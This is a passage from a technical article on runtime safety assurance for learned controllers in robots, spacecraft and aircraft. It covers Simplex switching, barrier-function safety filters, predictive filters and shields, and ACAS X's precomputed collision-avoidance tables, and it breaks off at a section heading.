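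The stored plan can also be less restrictive than the original backup. In a test with four aircraft, the networks alone made large detours to keep them at least 5,342 feet apart, whereas the monitored system allowed separations as small as 1,600 feet and stayed closer to the intended routes. The learned controller's freedom depends on the planner, because the monitor rejects even a harmless command if the planner fails to find a safe continuation.

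This approach requires computing time during operation. On a laptop, the simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft. Simulating a one-minute plan for 15 aircraft, one after another, would take about 16 seconds, but the test used a new command every two seconds. A real system would need faster code or more processors, or it would keep falling back on old plans. Uncertainty about the sensors or the weather requires more computation, because the monitor must check every possible outcome of a plan. That took about 2 milliseconds for seven robots with simple linear motion, but Mehmood and colleagues consider such calculations currently intractable for large nonlinear systems.

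### Handing control back

In the original Simplex design, the backup controller stayed in charge once it had taken over. That is simple, but it ends the mission after one mistake. If the switch instead returns control to the learned controller as soon as the state allows, it can alternate rapidly between the two, which engineers call chatter.

In the example of the robot and the wall, full braking at 10 metres per second shrinks the distance at which the switch must act by 11.8 metres per second, while the distance to the wall shrinks at only 10. A moment of braking therefore puts the robot back on the permitted side of the threshold, and if the learned controller then accelerates again, the switch trips again. The basic safety result still holds, because every handover takes place inside the recoverable set, but the repeated braking wears the brakes and gives any passengers an unpleasant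 ride. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) adds that fast switching can make a system unstable even if each controller is stable by itself, so it requires the backup controller to run for a minimum period, called a dwell time, before it gives up control.

Phan and colleagues propose two other rules for returning control to the learned controller. The monitor can simulate that controller for a number of steps and switch back only if no new intervention would follow, or it can wait until the state is a set distance from the switching threshold, much as the pendulum prototype did. The ground collision avoidance system holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a collision-free course. Safety filters, explained in the next section, avoid a full switch by making small corrections to the proposed command.

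A network that regains control may repeat the mistake that made the backup controller take over. Phan and colleagues therefore retrain the network while the backup is in charge, penalizing each command that would have taken the system out of the recoverable set. They compared ways of training pendulum networks on 1,000 random starting states. Networks trained on the backup's substitute commands proposed an unrecoverable command in every test run, while networks penalized for their own bad commands never did. Retraining improves performance, but the safety argument doesn't depend on its success.

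### Building the region while driving

A recoverable set calculated in advance normally has to hold in all the conditions the vehicle might meet. For a robot that follows a path, the set therefore shrinks to the states from which the backup controller can recover on every bend, left or right. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues calculate a separate recoverable set for each range of curvature, then combine only the relevant ones as the robot drives (*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, October 2026).

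Their delivery robot must stay within 1 metre of its path. Its state is its distance from the path and its heading error, and its backup controllers steer towards a point a short way ahead. The offline calculation first finds an ellipse of small errors within which the backup controller settles onto the path at any curvature. It uses contraction analysis, which is related to the Lyapunov method and checks whether neighbouring trajectories move closer together. The computer then divides the other states into cells and uses forward reachability on each. A cell is recoverable if every trajectory from it stays within 1 metre of the path and enters the ellipse within 3.5 seconds. If a cell fails, the computer splits it and tries again, up to a fixed limit. The calculation took about 100 minutes for one backup controller. The team tried 24 versions and kept two, a slower one with a larger recoverable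 region and a faster one.

During the drive, the monitor estimates the curvature ahead and finds the states common to all the corresponding regions. It predicts where the proposed command will take the robot and accepts the command if at least one backup controller could recover from there. After an intervention, the monitor can switch to the faster backup controller. It returns control to the learned controller once the robot is inside the ellipse by a set margin.

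The researchers ran 4,000 simulations using the same equations as the offline calculation, and reversed the main controller's steering for three seconds in each. Predicting one check (0.05 seconds) ahead was enough to keep every deviation below 1 metre. It was not enough in a more realistic simulation with wheel slip and sensor noise, or on the real robot. The table gives the largest deviations that Jäger and colleagues recorded on circular paths with deliberate faults.

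| How far ahead the monitor predicts | Realistic simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 seconds | 3.28 m | 11.44 m |
| 0.25 seconds | 1.22 m | 2.31 m |
| 0.5 seconds | 0.81 m | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 seconds | 0.47 m | 0.68 m |

With a 0.5-second prediction, each backup controller kept the real robot within the limit when used alone. When the monitor could choose between them, the robot broke the limit three times in 43 interventions, which the researchers traced to switches directly to the faster controller. They then lengthened the prediction to 0.6 seconds and tested a neural network that had learned to drive from human examples. In three runs on an urban track, the monitor intervened briefly about once per run, and the robot stayed within 0.42 metres of the path. The monitor's decisions took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at most, within a 50-millisecond control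 cycle.

The low computing load is the strongest result. The safety evidence is weaker, because the offline proof leaves out wheel slip, motor delays and acceleration limits, and the team chose the prediction time by experiment to compensate. The monitor also has to estimate the curvature correctly. Averaging over a long stretch of path reduces noise but can hide a sharp bend, so the monitor may use too large a region. Jäger and colleagues propose including the missing effects in the offline calculation, so that the proof would determine the margin.

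## Filters and shields that correct single actions

When a switch hands control to the backup controller, it discards the learned controller's whole command, including the parts that were harmless. A safety filter keeps as much of the command as it can. It works out which commands are safe in the present state and passes on the one closest to the learned controller's proposal:

$$u_{\text{act}} = \arg\min_{u \in S(x)} \lVert u - u_{\text{des}} \rVert^2$$

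Here u_des is the proposed command, S(x) contains the commands that are safe in state x, and u_act is the command sent to the motors. Suppose a drone's network outputs a command to accelerate at 3 metres per second squared forwards and 2 to the right, but a wall ahead limits forward acceleration to 1. The filter sends 1 forwards and 2 to the right. If the proposed command is already safe, the filter passes it unchanged.

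According to Hobbs and colleagues, a designer must prove that every command in S(x) keeps the system inside a chosen set of safe states, and that S(x) contains at least one command for every state in that set. Without the second condition, the filter could have no safe command to issue. Because the filter searches all the commands the motors can deliver, the chosen set can be larger than the recoverable set of any single backup controller. If the command enters the equations of motion linearly, as a force usually does, the search is a quadratic program, a standard problem that solvers can solve whenever a solution exists. Engineers have built such filters for lane keeping, walking robots, exoskeletons and the Robotarium, a robot swarm that researchers can operate remotely.

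### Limiting the robot's acceleration

To find the safe commands, designers often use a control barrier function, a number h that is positive inside the chosen set and zero on its boundary. For the robot approaching a wall, a natural choice is the distance that would remain after full braking:

$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

where d is the distance to the wall, v the speed and b the maximum braking rate. The filter has to stop h from falling below zero. It could simply forbid any fall once h reaches zero, but no real filter can count on acting at exactly that moment. The usual condition therefore applies everywhere and tightens as h shrinks:

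$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h$$

With α at 1 per second, a robot with a margin of 17.5 metres may let it shrink at up to 17.5 metres per second, and a robot with a margin of 1 metre at up to 1 metre per second. The margin can shrink towards zero but never reaches it.

The condition becomes a limit on acceleration once it includes the robot's motion. The distance d falls at rate v, and the speed changes at the commanded acceleration a, so h changes at a rate of −v − va/b. Requiring this to be at least −αh, and dividing by v while the robot moves towards the wall, gives

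$$a \le b\left(\frac{\alpha h}{v} - 1\right).$$

The robot in the earlier braking example needs 12.5 metres to stop from 10 metres per second with b at 4. If it is 30 metres from the wall, h is 17.5. With α at 1, the limit is +3, and a proposed acceleration of +2 passes. With α at 0.5, the limit is −0.5, and the filter replaces the same proposal with gentle braking. As h approaches zero, the limit approaches −4, which is full braking. The brakes can therefore always meet the condition, so the filter can always find an allowed acceleration.

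A barrier function that used only the distance would not work. The distance changes at a rate set by the speed, so the acceleration would not appear in the condition and the filter could not limit it.

A higher α gives the learned controller more room to manoeuvre but makes the filter's corrections later and sharper. A robot cruising at a steady 10 metres per second gets its first correction 32.5 metres from the wall if α is 0.5, 22.5 metres away if α is 1, and 14.5 metres away if α is 5. The robot in the model stays safe with any positive α, but a high value can be dangerous on a real robot because corrections take time to act. If the correction at 14.5 metres took 0.3 seconds to act, the robot would be 11.5 metres from the wall and could no longer stop in time. A designer would have to account for this delay in h.

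Small corrections also avoid the chatter that a switch can produce, although the filter needs more computing and the derivatives of h. Finding h is harder, but it sometimes follows from the physics. To keep a spacecraft from spinning too fast, Hobbs and colleagues cap its rotational energy, and the filter limits how quickly the thrusters may add energy. Zero thrust is always safe because it leaves the energy unchanged. For most systems, however, designers have to compute a suitable set with the methods used for recoverable sets.

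### Predictive safety filters

A filter can avoid computing a large set in advance by planning during operation. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, proposed a predictive safety filter that solves this problem at every step:

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \lVert u_{\text{des}} - u_0 \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_{i+1} = f(x_i, u_i), \quad x_i \text{ safe}, \quad x_N \in S_T$$

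The filter searches for N commands, each within the motors' limits, that take the system from its current state x₀ through safe states to a terminal set S_T. In that set, a simple known controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. For the robot, the terminal set could be the states where it stands still in front of the wall. Among all such plans, the filter picks one whose first command is as close as possible to the proposed one, and it carries out only that command before planning again.

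If the predictive filter finds no new plan of full length, it searches for a shorter one. In the model, the rest of the previous plan always qualifies, as in the black-box Simplex architecture of Mehmood and colleagues. The monitor in that architecture can only accept or reject a proposal, whereas the predictive filter can adjust it.

A filter that plans ahead can leave the learned controller more freedom than a barrier condition does. Suppose the robot is 20 metres from the wall at 10 metres per second, and the learned controller again proposes +2. The barrier condition with α at 1 requires braking at 1 metre per second squared. A predictive filter that plans four seconds ahead in half-second steps would allow acceleration of about +1.7 for one step, because the robot could still stop in time. But the predictive filter is more complex. It depends on an optimisation program that also needs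 assurance and must finish on time at every step, while the barrier filter for this robot is one line of arithmetic.

The 2018 method also works with a model estimated from data. It plans with the expected motion, surrounds it with a tube that widens into the future, and tightens the limits on that motion so that the whole tube stays safe. The filter then keeps the system within its limits for the entire run with at least the probability the designer chose. The proof assumes that the estimated uncertainty is right. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, warn that minor deviations from the model's assumptions can make the filter fail. They add a second planning problem that steers the system back to where the original filter works. This problem always has a solution because it penalizes violations instead of forbidding them, so the system may exceed its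 limits on the way back.

### How to build a shield

Some safety rules cannot be expressed as a single smooth number. For example, a rule that a valve, once opened, must stay open for three seconds depends on the past as well as the present. A shield is a safety filter for rules like this, and it works on a simplified model with a finite number of states. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a four-step method, which a tiny grid can illustrate.

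The first step is to build an abstract model of the surroundings. The model may leave out detail, but it must include everything that can really happen. For example, a robot on a row of five squares can try to move left, stay or move right. Square 3 is icy. If the robot tries to move left from there, it may reach square 2 or slide to square 4, and any other action sends it to square 4. From square 4, it always slides to square 5, which is a pit.

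The second step is to write the safety rule, here "never enter square 5". Engineers write such rules in temporal logic, a notation with operators such as "always" and "next", and a program translates each rule into a state machine that records whether the rule still holds.

The third step combines the model and the rule into a game. The robot chooses an action, and an imaginary opponent chooses the worst outcome that the model permits. A computer finds the losing squares by working backwards from the pit in square 5. Square 4 is a losing square because every action there leads to square 5. Square 3 is next, because whatever the robot does there, the opponent can make it slide to square 4. Square 2 is safe because the robot can stay or go left. The computer finds no more losing squares in the next round, so it stops.

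The fourth step stores the actions that avoid the losing squares whatever the opponent does.

| Square | Where the robot can go next | Result of the game | Allowed actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 or 2 | Safe | Stay, right |
| 2 | 1, 2 or 3 | Safe | Left, stay |
| 3 (ice) | 2 or 4 if it steers left, otherwise 4 | Loses in round 2 | None |
| 4 (ice) | 5 | Loses in round 1 | None |
| 5 (pit) | | Unsafe | None |

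The finished shield is a lookup in this table. It forbids a move right from square 2, three squares before the pit, although the robot might have escaped from square 3. It would forbid the move even if a slide happened only once in a million attempts, because the rule is that the robot must never enter the pit. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields forbid nothing more than necessary, meaning that every forbidden action could lead to a violation in some environment consistent with the model.

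The main worked example is a hot water tank that holds 100 litres. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second, up to 1 litre per second flows out, and each valve setting must last at least three seconds. The learned controller is trained to save energy without being given a model of how consumption depends on the water level. The combined game has 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second. The shield prevents the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds at the maximum inflow could add 6 litres and the level must stay below 100.

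The size of the game depends on the abstract model and the rule, so with a good abstraction, a shield can protect a complicated system. For a simulated car that had to avoid walls, Alshiekh and colleagues gave the shield only information about which side of the car was within 60 pixels of a wall. But the guarantee holds only while the system behaves as the model allows. The game counts any event outside the model as a win for the controller, because a shield can't be designed to handle events that its model rules out. If the tank's inflow reached 3 litres per second, the guarantee would no longer apply.

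Proving safety for many models at once can weaken this dependence. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) constructs a single shield for a family of possible transition probabilities. Its central theorem is that the shield always leaves at least one allowed action and is sound under every model in the family. An engineer no longer needs the exact probabilities, but still has to show that the real system belongs to the family.

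### Training with the safety layer switched on

Many learned controllers come from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a reward for good results and gradually changes its policy to earn more. On real hardware, a bad trial can wreck the machine. Engineers therefore have a reason to switch on the safety layer during training, but doing so also changes what the controller learns.

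Alshiekh and colleagues describe two places for a shield. If it comes before the learner, it removes unsafe actions from the learner's choices. If it comes after, it replaces any unsafe choice, and the designer can either penalize the original choice or give it the reward that the replacement earned, though the second option gives the learner no reason to avoid unsafe choices. They say the shield must stay on after training in both cases. In their simulated driving task, the unshielded learner was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded one never crashed and learned faster. In the video game Seaquest, the shield enforced its rules without changing the score.

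Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) were more sceptical of such gains in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*. When they tried to replicate published comparisons of safe training methods, they found that some gave the safe learner easier starting positions or more carefully tuned settings. After they corrected for this, almost all the improvements disappeared. They then compared 880 learned controllers on three simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, docking a spacecraft in two dimensions, and docking one in three. They trained each version from ten random starting points and tested every controller with the safety layer on and off. A large drop in performance without the layer meant that the controller had come to depend on it.

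The controllers sometimes did. The table gives the average share of successful runs for one training algorithm (PPO) and one type of switching layer. "Punished" means a controller lost reward whenever the layer intervened during training.

| Task | Interventions punished? | Success with the layer | Success without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pendulum | Yes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
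| Docking, two dimensions | No | 0.92 | 0.34 |
| Docking, two dimensions | Yes | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| Docking, three dimensions | No | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Docking, three dimensions | Yes | 0.89 | 0.92 |

Whether a controller became dependent on the layer varied with the random starting point, and punishment made dependence less likely but did not rule it out. A controller can also have a high success rate without the layer and still depend on it for safety. With a different switching layer on the two-dimensional task, unpunished controllers docked in 85% of runs with the layer and 83% without it. The layer intervened in about 242 of the 349 steps in an average run, and without it the controllers broke a safety limit in about 155 of 230 steps. Punished controllers needed the layer about once per run.

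Recording the layer's replacement action as if the controller had chosen it worked worst with PPO. Pendulum controllers trained this way lasted an average of 65 out of 200 steps when run without the layer. Phan and colleagues had a similar result when they trained networks on a backup controller's substitute commands. Docking controllers trained with filters that made small corrections succeeded earlier than those trained with switches, but needed more training data to reach a high reward. Hamilton and colleagues suggest that a switch lets the controller explore more because it waits until the last moment to intervene. Overall, the most reliable training method used no safety layer and penalized violations instead, which is practical only in simulation.

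The proof of a safety layer holds for any controller, including one that depends on the layer. But a dependent controller uses the layer far more often, so an error in the layer's model has many more chances to matter, and the controller offers little protection if the layer fails. The experiment covered small networks and simple tasks, and it did not test how large the punishment should be.

A more recent result favours training with the layer. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), a network chooses both a command and how long to wait before the next one, and longer waits reduce communication. With the layer and its penalty, the average wait was 0.385 seconds for a pendulum, 0.308 for a pole on a cart and 0.281 for a quadrotor drone. Without them, the waits fell to 0.266, 0.167 and 0.222 seconds, and the cart and the drone also held their states less tightly. The experiment removed the layer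 and the penalty together, so it cannot separate their effects. Hamilton and colleagues' results suggest that the penalty may account for much of the benefit. When the network could not vary the wait, the layer overrode 80.6% of its commands to the pendulum, so a conventional controller supplied most of the commands. A good score for a protected system therefore means little unless the intervention rate is also reported.

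### Barrier functions that are neural networks

Because barrier functions are hard to find, researchers also train neural networks that take a state and return h, often together with the controller. This helps with the search, but the learned barrier function then needs verification, just as the learned controller did. It may violate the barrier condition in states that nobody tested, and it can then certify a dangerous state as safe.

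A verification program can check the condition over the whole state space, but the time this takes grows quickly with the size of the network. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, tested this on a simulated satellite approaching another, with six variables for position and velocity. A barrier network with two layers of 8 units took 50 seconds to verify, and one with four layers took 253 seconds. With eight layers of 16 units, the program had not finished after two hours. It rejected a network with sixteen such layers in 6 seconds, because one counterexample is enough to reject a network.

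They instead check only the states that the satellite could reach soon. At each step, a monitor uses the current state and the known thrust limits to calculate a region that contains every state reachable within a set time, then tests the barrier condition in that region. Each unit in the network outputs either zero or a weighted sum, so the states divide into regions where the whole network is linear, and within each one the check reduces to a set of linear inequalities. The monitor needs no information about how the controller works.

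The method comes with a theorem about timing. Suppose the monitor observes the satellite every 0.1 seconds and the fail-safe response needs 5 seconds' notice. If each check covers the next 5.2 seconds and finishes within 0.1 seconds, and the predicted region contains the satellite's path, then every positive verdict guarantees that the barrier condition holds along that path for at least the next 5 seconds.

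In the simulations, the average check took less than 16 milliseconds, even when it covered the next 20 seconds. But the theorem requires every check to finish on time, which an average does not establish. Henzinger and colleagues note that checks near the edge of the certified region may involve many more pieces of the network and take longer.

The number of warnings also depends on how far ahead the monitor checks. For the faulty sixteen-layer network, it raised warnings in 5 of 323 runs when checking 4 seconds ahead and in 181 when checking 20 seconds ahead. The shorter check missed most of the network's faults because the satellite could not reach them within 4 seconds, so a faulty barrier function may be good enough for part of the state space. The longer check covers many states that the satellite will never visit, so some of its warnings would interrupt a flight that was going well.

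A positive verdict holds only for the chosen period, and only if the model of the satellite's motion is right. A warning helps only if a backup controller can still recover the satellite. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that a fail-safe may react too late if the satellite is close to leaving the certified region.

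## Computing the policy offline and storing it as a table

The safety layers described so far allow engineers to use a controller that nobody has examined. The designers of ACAS X instead computed the whole policy in advance, stored it as a table of numbers and submitted the table itself for approval. ACAS X is the last layer of protection against a mid-air collision, after air traffic control and the pilots' own lookout, so there is no simpler system to correct it if it gives bad advice.

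### The rules that ACAS X replaces

TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, is mandatory on large passenger aircraft. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes its logic as rules applied to straight-line predictions. TCAS extends the present paths of both aircraft and alerts if the time to closest approach and the predicted miss distance are both below their thresholds. It then projects a standard climb and a standard descent, each starting after a five-second pilot delay, and picks the direction that gives more vertical separation. In that direction, it chooses the mildest advisory that achieves the required separation, which is 400 feet in their example.

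The full logic has many more rules to allow for sensor errors and to decide when to strengthen or reverse an advisory. In 2002, two aircraft with TCAS collided over Überlingen in Germany. TCAS had told one pilot to climb, but he followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend, while the other crew descended as TCAS advised. According to *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012), reversing the second crew's advisory would have prevented the collision, but the rules did not allow it. Developers later added a fix for that situation. The system as a whole was hard to understand, even though each rule was readable. Katz and colleagues note that any change to the rules can affect collision risk and alert rates in ways that are hard to predict, so even small changes need extensive analysis.

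### A model of an encounter

Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos (2011), in *Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming*, argued that people are better at describing aircraft behavior and the outcomes people want than at writing robust rules. They represented an encounter as a Markov decision process, a model of repeated decisions that specifies the possible states, the available actions, the probability of each next state, and a cost for each action in each state. The probabilities may depend only on the present state and action, so the state must include anything from the past that still matters.

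The state has five variables: the intruder's relative altitude, the vertical speeds of the two aircraft, the time to closest horizontal approach, and the advisory on display combined with the seconds left before the pilot responds. The time variable stands in for all the horizontal motion, which a climb or descent does not affect. Without it, the grid would need several more variables and be too large. With 21 values for the altitude and for each vertical speed, 41 for the time and 23 for the advisory, the grid has 8.7 million states. The unmanned version, ACAS Xu, also advises turns. Its horizontal logic needs seven variables, as *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) describes.

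In the 2011 model, the system can issue no advisory or tell the pilot to climb or descend at 1,500 feet per minute. It can later reverse an advisory or strengthen it to 2,500 feet per minute. Aircraft that are not following an advisory accelerate up or down at random, typically by about 3 feet per second squared. The pilot responds to a first advisory after exactly five seconds and to later ones after three.

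The computed policy issued no new advisory in the last five seconds before a collision. Under the model's fixed delay, the pilot could not respond in time, so an advisory would only have added a penalty. Real pilots sometimes respond faster. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer warn in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models* that departures from the assumed response can reduce safety, and they replaced the fixed delay with a range of possible responses.

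The designers set the costs to reflect their priorities. The worst outcome is a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. The table compares the main costs in the 2011 model with those in *Optimized Airborne Collision Avoidance in Mixed Equipage Environments* (Asmar and Kochenderfer, 2013).

| Event | Cost in 2011 | Cost in 2013 |
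|---|---|---|
| Near mid-air collision | 1 | 1 |
| New advisory | 0.01 | 0.0025 |
| Strengthened advisory | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| Reversed advisory | 0.01 | 0.008 |

Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos say that they chose the 2011 penalties "somewhat arbitrarily". The 2013 penalties came from several rounds of tuning. One near mid-air collision carries the same penalty as 100 new advisories in the 2011 set and 400 in the 2013 set. A pilot or regulator can understand this ratio and object to it.

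### Working backwards from the collision

Dynamic programming finds the policy with the lowest expected cost by starting at the moment of closest approach and working backwards. Let Q_k(s,a) be the expected cost of taking action a in state s with k steps left, if the system makes the best choice at every later step. Then

$$Q_k(s,a) = C(s,a) + \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,\min_{a'} Q_{k-1}(s',a')$$

where C is the immediate cost and T is the probability of moving to state s′. Each column of the table therefore needs only the column that the computer has just finished.

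The following toy example is small enough to work by hand. The state is the aircraft's altitude relative to an intruder, measured in cells. If the aircraft is in the intruder's cell at closest approach, they collide, which carries a penalty of 1. Each step with an advisory carries a penalty of 0.10. Without an advisory, the aircraft stays in its cell with probability 0.5 and moves one cell up or down with probability 0.25 each. An advisory moves it one cell in the chosen direction with probability 0.8; otherwise it stays in its cell.

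Suppose the aircraft is at the intruder's altitude with one step left. Waiting has an expected penalty of 0.50, the probability of staying at that altitude and colliding. An advisory has a penalty of 0.10 plus 0.20 for the chance of collision. The total is 0.30, so the system should alert. If the aircraft is one cell above or below the intruder, waiting has an expected penalty of 0.25, while an advisory to move away has a penalty of 0.10 because it cannot lead to a collision.

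With two steps left at equal altitude, the calculation uses these results:

$$\text{alert: } 0.10 + 0.8 \times 0.10 + 0.2 \times 0.30 = 0.24$$

$$\text{wait: } 0.5 \times 0.30 + 0.5 \times 0.10 = 0.20$$

The best policy is now to wait. The next table gives the cost of waiting, then the cost of the best advisory, with the lower one in bold.

| Distance from the intruder's altitude | One step left | Two steps left | Three steps left |
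|---|---|---|---|
| Two cells | **0** / 0.10 | **0.025** / 0.10 | **0.043** / 0.105 |
| One cell | 0.25 / **0.10** | 0.125 / **0.12** | **0.116** / 0.144 |
| Same altitude | 0.50 / **0.30** | **0.20** / 0.24 | **0.16** / 0.236 |

With two steps left, the policy alerts if the aircraft is one cell away from the intruder but waits if the two are at the same altitude, where the danger is greatest. Half the time, the aircraft will drift out of the intruder's cell by itself, and a single advisory can then keep it clear.

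This policy is optimal, but not the safest. Waiting at equal altitude leads to a collision 10% of the time, compared with 4% for alerting at once. The policy still waits because waiting saves one step of advisory. If an advisory cost 0.05 per step, alerting would cost 0.14 and waiting 0.15, so the optimal policy would alert.

The real tables contain a similar gap. When both aircraft are level and at nearly the same altitude, the computed policy delays its alert until it is clearer which one will end up higher, because an early alert could choose the wrong direction and have to be reversed. Kochenderfer and colleagues report that this delay surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years.

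Like Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, the calculation works through a grid of states, but it averages over possible outcomes instead of assuming the worst one. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos rejected worst-case prediction because it can produce too many alerts, which may send aircraft into other traffic and lead pilots to ignore advisories. Without worst-case prediction, the optimised table provides neither a recoverable set nor a guarantee against collision.

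Computing the 2011 table took less than a minute on one processor core, and the table occupied 263 megabytes. The 2012 version took about ten minutes and 300 megabytes. According to *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022), developers have produced the logic for every ACAS X variant this way.

### Looking up an advisory in flight

Once a second, the system estimates the state, looks up the cost of each available advisory and issues the one with the lowest cost. In one simulated encounter from the 2011 report, the intruder was climbing towards the aircraft's altitude. The cost was 0.012 for a descent, 0.013 for no advisory and 0.020 for a climb, so the system advised a descent. The two aircraft passed 396 feet apart vertically. In the same encounter, TCAS advised a climb and reversed it ten seconds later, and the vertical separation was 94 feet.

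The actual state usually lies between grid points, so the system averages each action's costs at the surrounding points, giving nearer points more weight, and chooses the action with the lowest average. The table stores the cost of every action, rather than just the best action, because the system can't average "climb" and "descend". In the toy example, suppose the aircraft is 40% of the way from the intruder's cell to the one above, with two steps left. Waiting costs 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.125, or 0.17, and climbing costs 0.192, so the system waits.

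It handles sensor uncertainty in a similar way. Suppose that with one step left, the sensors put the aircraft one cell above the intruder with probability 0.6 and one cell below with probability 0.4. A system that used only the more likely position would advise a climb, at an apparent cost of 0.10. But a climb has a cost of 0.90 if the aircraft is below, so the expected cost of climbing is 0.42. Waiting has a cost of 0.25 in either position, so it is the better choice.

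This method, called QMDP, assumes that all uncertainty will disappear at the next step. It therefore gives an action no credit for reducing uncertainty, and Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos note that it tends to fail on problems where that matters. If there are several intruders, ACAS X finds each advisory's worst result across all of them and issues the advisory whose worst result is best.

### Costs written by hand

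Some requirements don't fit into the offline calculation. For example, a rule against changing an advisory within ten seconds would need another state variable to record how long the advisory had been displayed. For such requirements, Asmar and Kochenderfer describe online costs, which the system adds to the table's values during flight.

| Situation | Added cost |
|---|---|
| Any advisory below 900 feet | Infinite |
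| A descent at 1,500 feet per minute below 1,000 feet | Infinite |
| Any advisory in the first 3 seconds of tracking an intruder | Infinite |
| An advisory that conflicts with a message from an aircraft with priority | Infinite |
| A reversal within 10 seconds of the last advisory | 0.05 |
| A new advisory within 10 seconds of the end of the last one | 0.05 |

The altitude limits have a second, higher threshold to prevent chatter. A descending aircraft can receive advisories down to 900 feet, but a climbing one receives none until it passes 1,100.

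The priority rule coordinates two equipped aircraft. When one selects a climb, it sends the other a message not to climb. If both choose the same direction at once, the aircraft with the lower transponder address keeps its choice and the other must reverse.

An infinite cost works much like a shield, because it removes an action whatever the table contains. An engineer can state it in one line, trace it to a requirement and test it. Even a corrupted or badly optimised table could not produce a descent at 500 feet, provided that the altitude reading and the code were correct.

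These rules guard against hitting the ground or manoeuvring into a cooperating aircraft, but only the table requires an advisory when a midair collision is imminent, which is the hazard ACAS X exists to prevent. At low altitude, the rules switch off this protection because the designers judged advisories there more dangerous than no advisories. ACAS X has no backup controller with a recoverable set of its own.

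The finite costs are even weaker. A penalty of 0.05 discourages a reversal, but the system still reverses if the table's cost for doing so is lower than the alternatives by more than 0.05. The designers also computed the table without the coordination rules, as if the system would be free to choose any advisory later. Asmar and Kochenderfer acknowledge that the table's costs may therefore be inaccurate.

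Hard rules can also conflict, so a safety filter needs a proof that at least one safe command always remains. The 2013 settings put an infinite penalty on ending an advisory in the second after another aircraft has forced a reversal. If the aircraft sank through 900 feet in that second, every option would have an infinite penalty, and the designers would need another rule to choose between them.

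### What a fixed table offers a regulator

The optimisation ends before approval begins, so aircraft fly with the same table that the regulator examined. That table always gives the same costs for the same inputs. If a network kept learning in service, evidence about the approved version would not apply to later versions. Networks with frozen weights also avoid this problem, including those that researchers have trained to compress these tables.

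A table also has a finite number of entries, so a computer can check every one. Between grid points, the interpolated cost of an action always lies between the lowest and highest costs at the surrounding points. Testing a network at selected inputs does not give similar bounds on its outputs for the inputs between them.

The software around the table is also short. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos point out that manufacturers have little code to write, and so fewer chances to make errors, and that they can check their work against a set of test encounters. To change the advice, a manufacturer loads a new table without changing the code. Slides from the Federal Aviation Administration list three ways to modify ACAS X: changing the assumed dynamics, the offline costs or the online costs.

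RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe publish the standards for ACAS X. Katz and colleagues explain that the TCAS standard gives the logic in informal pseudocode, which computers can't run, while the ACAS X standard gives it in the programming language Julia. Manufacturers combine this logic with the supplied tables. Moss (2015), in slides from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, calls the older practice of specifying software in English and pseudocode costly and error-prone. Manufacturers can test their own software against an executable specification. They don't have to use Julia, because EUROCAE's *MOPS for ACAS Xa with ACAS Xo Functionality* describes the algorithms generally enough to suit many languages and kinds of hardware.

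### What an auditor cannot read

Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos concede that the table is "not directly informative to a human", so they plot it. Each plot uses colour to show the best action at every altitude and time, with the two vertical speeds and the current advisory held fixed. Covering the 2011 grid would take 10,143 such plots. An auditor can look at a few dozen and search the rest by computer, but only for kinds of error the auditor already knows to look for.

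Even a single entry can be hard to judge. In some states, the policy advises a climb although the intruder is above, because the aircraft is already climbing fast and has too little time to level off and pass below. The entry looks like a mistake, and the stored cost doesn't show the reason for the choice, since it only sums up every future the model allows, weighted by probability. The best action at each grid point also doesn't determine what the system will do between grid points. In the toy example with uncertain sensors, the system waits, although an advisory would be better in each of the two possible states.

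An auditor who has the model and the costs can repeat the calculation and compare the results, which would reveal a corrupted entry or a programming error. But according to its scope statement on GlobalSpec, an online catalogue of standards, the algorithm description for ACAS X does not cover how the designers optimised the tables and refers readers to another document. An auditor who has only the algorithms and the finished table can check that the software uses the table correctly, but not that the values in it are correct.

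Repeating the calculation cannot reveal what the model leaves out. The 2012 version of ACAS X issued 2,783 more advisories than TCAS when aircraft approached closely spaced parallel runways. Kochenderfer and colleagues explain that the model did not include such approaches, which bring aircraft close together but are rarely dangerous unless somebody makes an error. Every number in the table could have been correct for that model, and the designers found the fault only when they ran the table on simulated encounters of this kind.

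## Estimating risk in simulation

Most of the evidence for the safety of ACAS X comes from simulated encounters like the ones that exposed the parallel-runway fault. Mid-air collisions are too rare to provide this evidence. Katz and colleagues put the current rate for jet airliners at about one in 650 million flight hours. Researchers can instead simulate millions of dangerous encounters and measure how often the system fails to resolve them.

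### Building an encounter model

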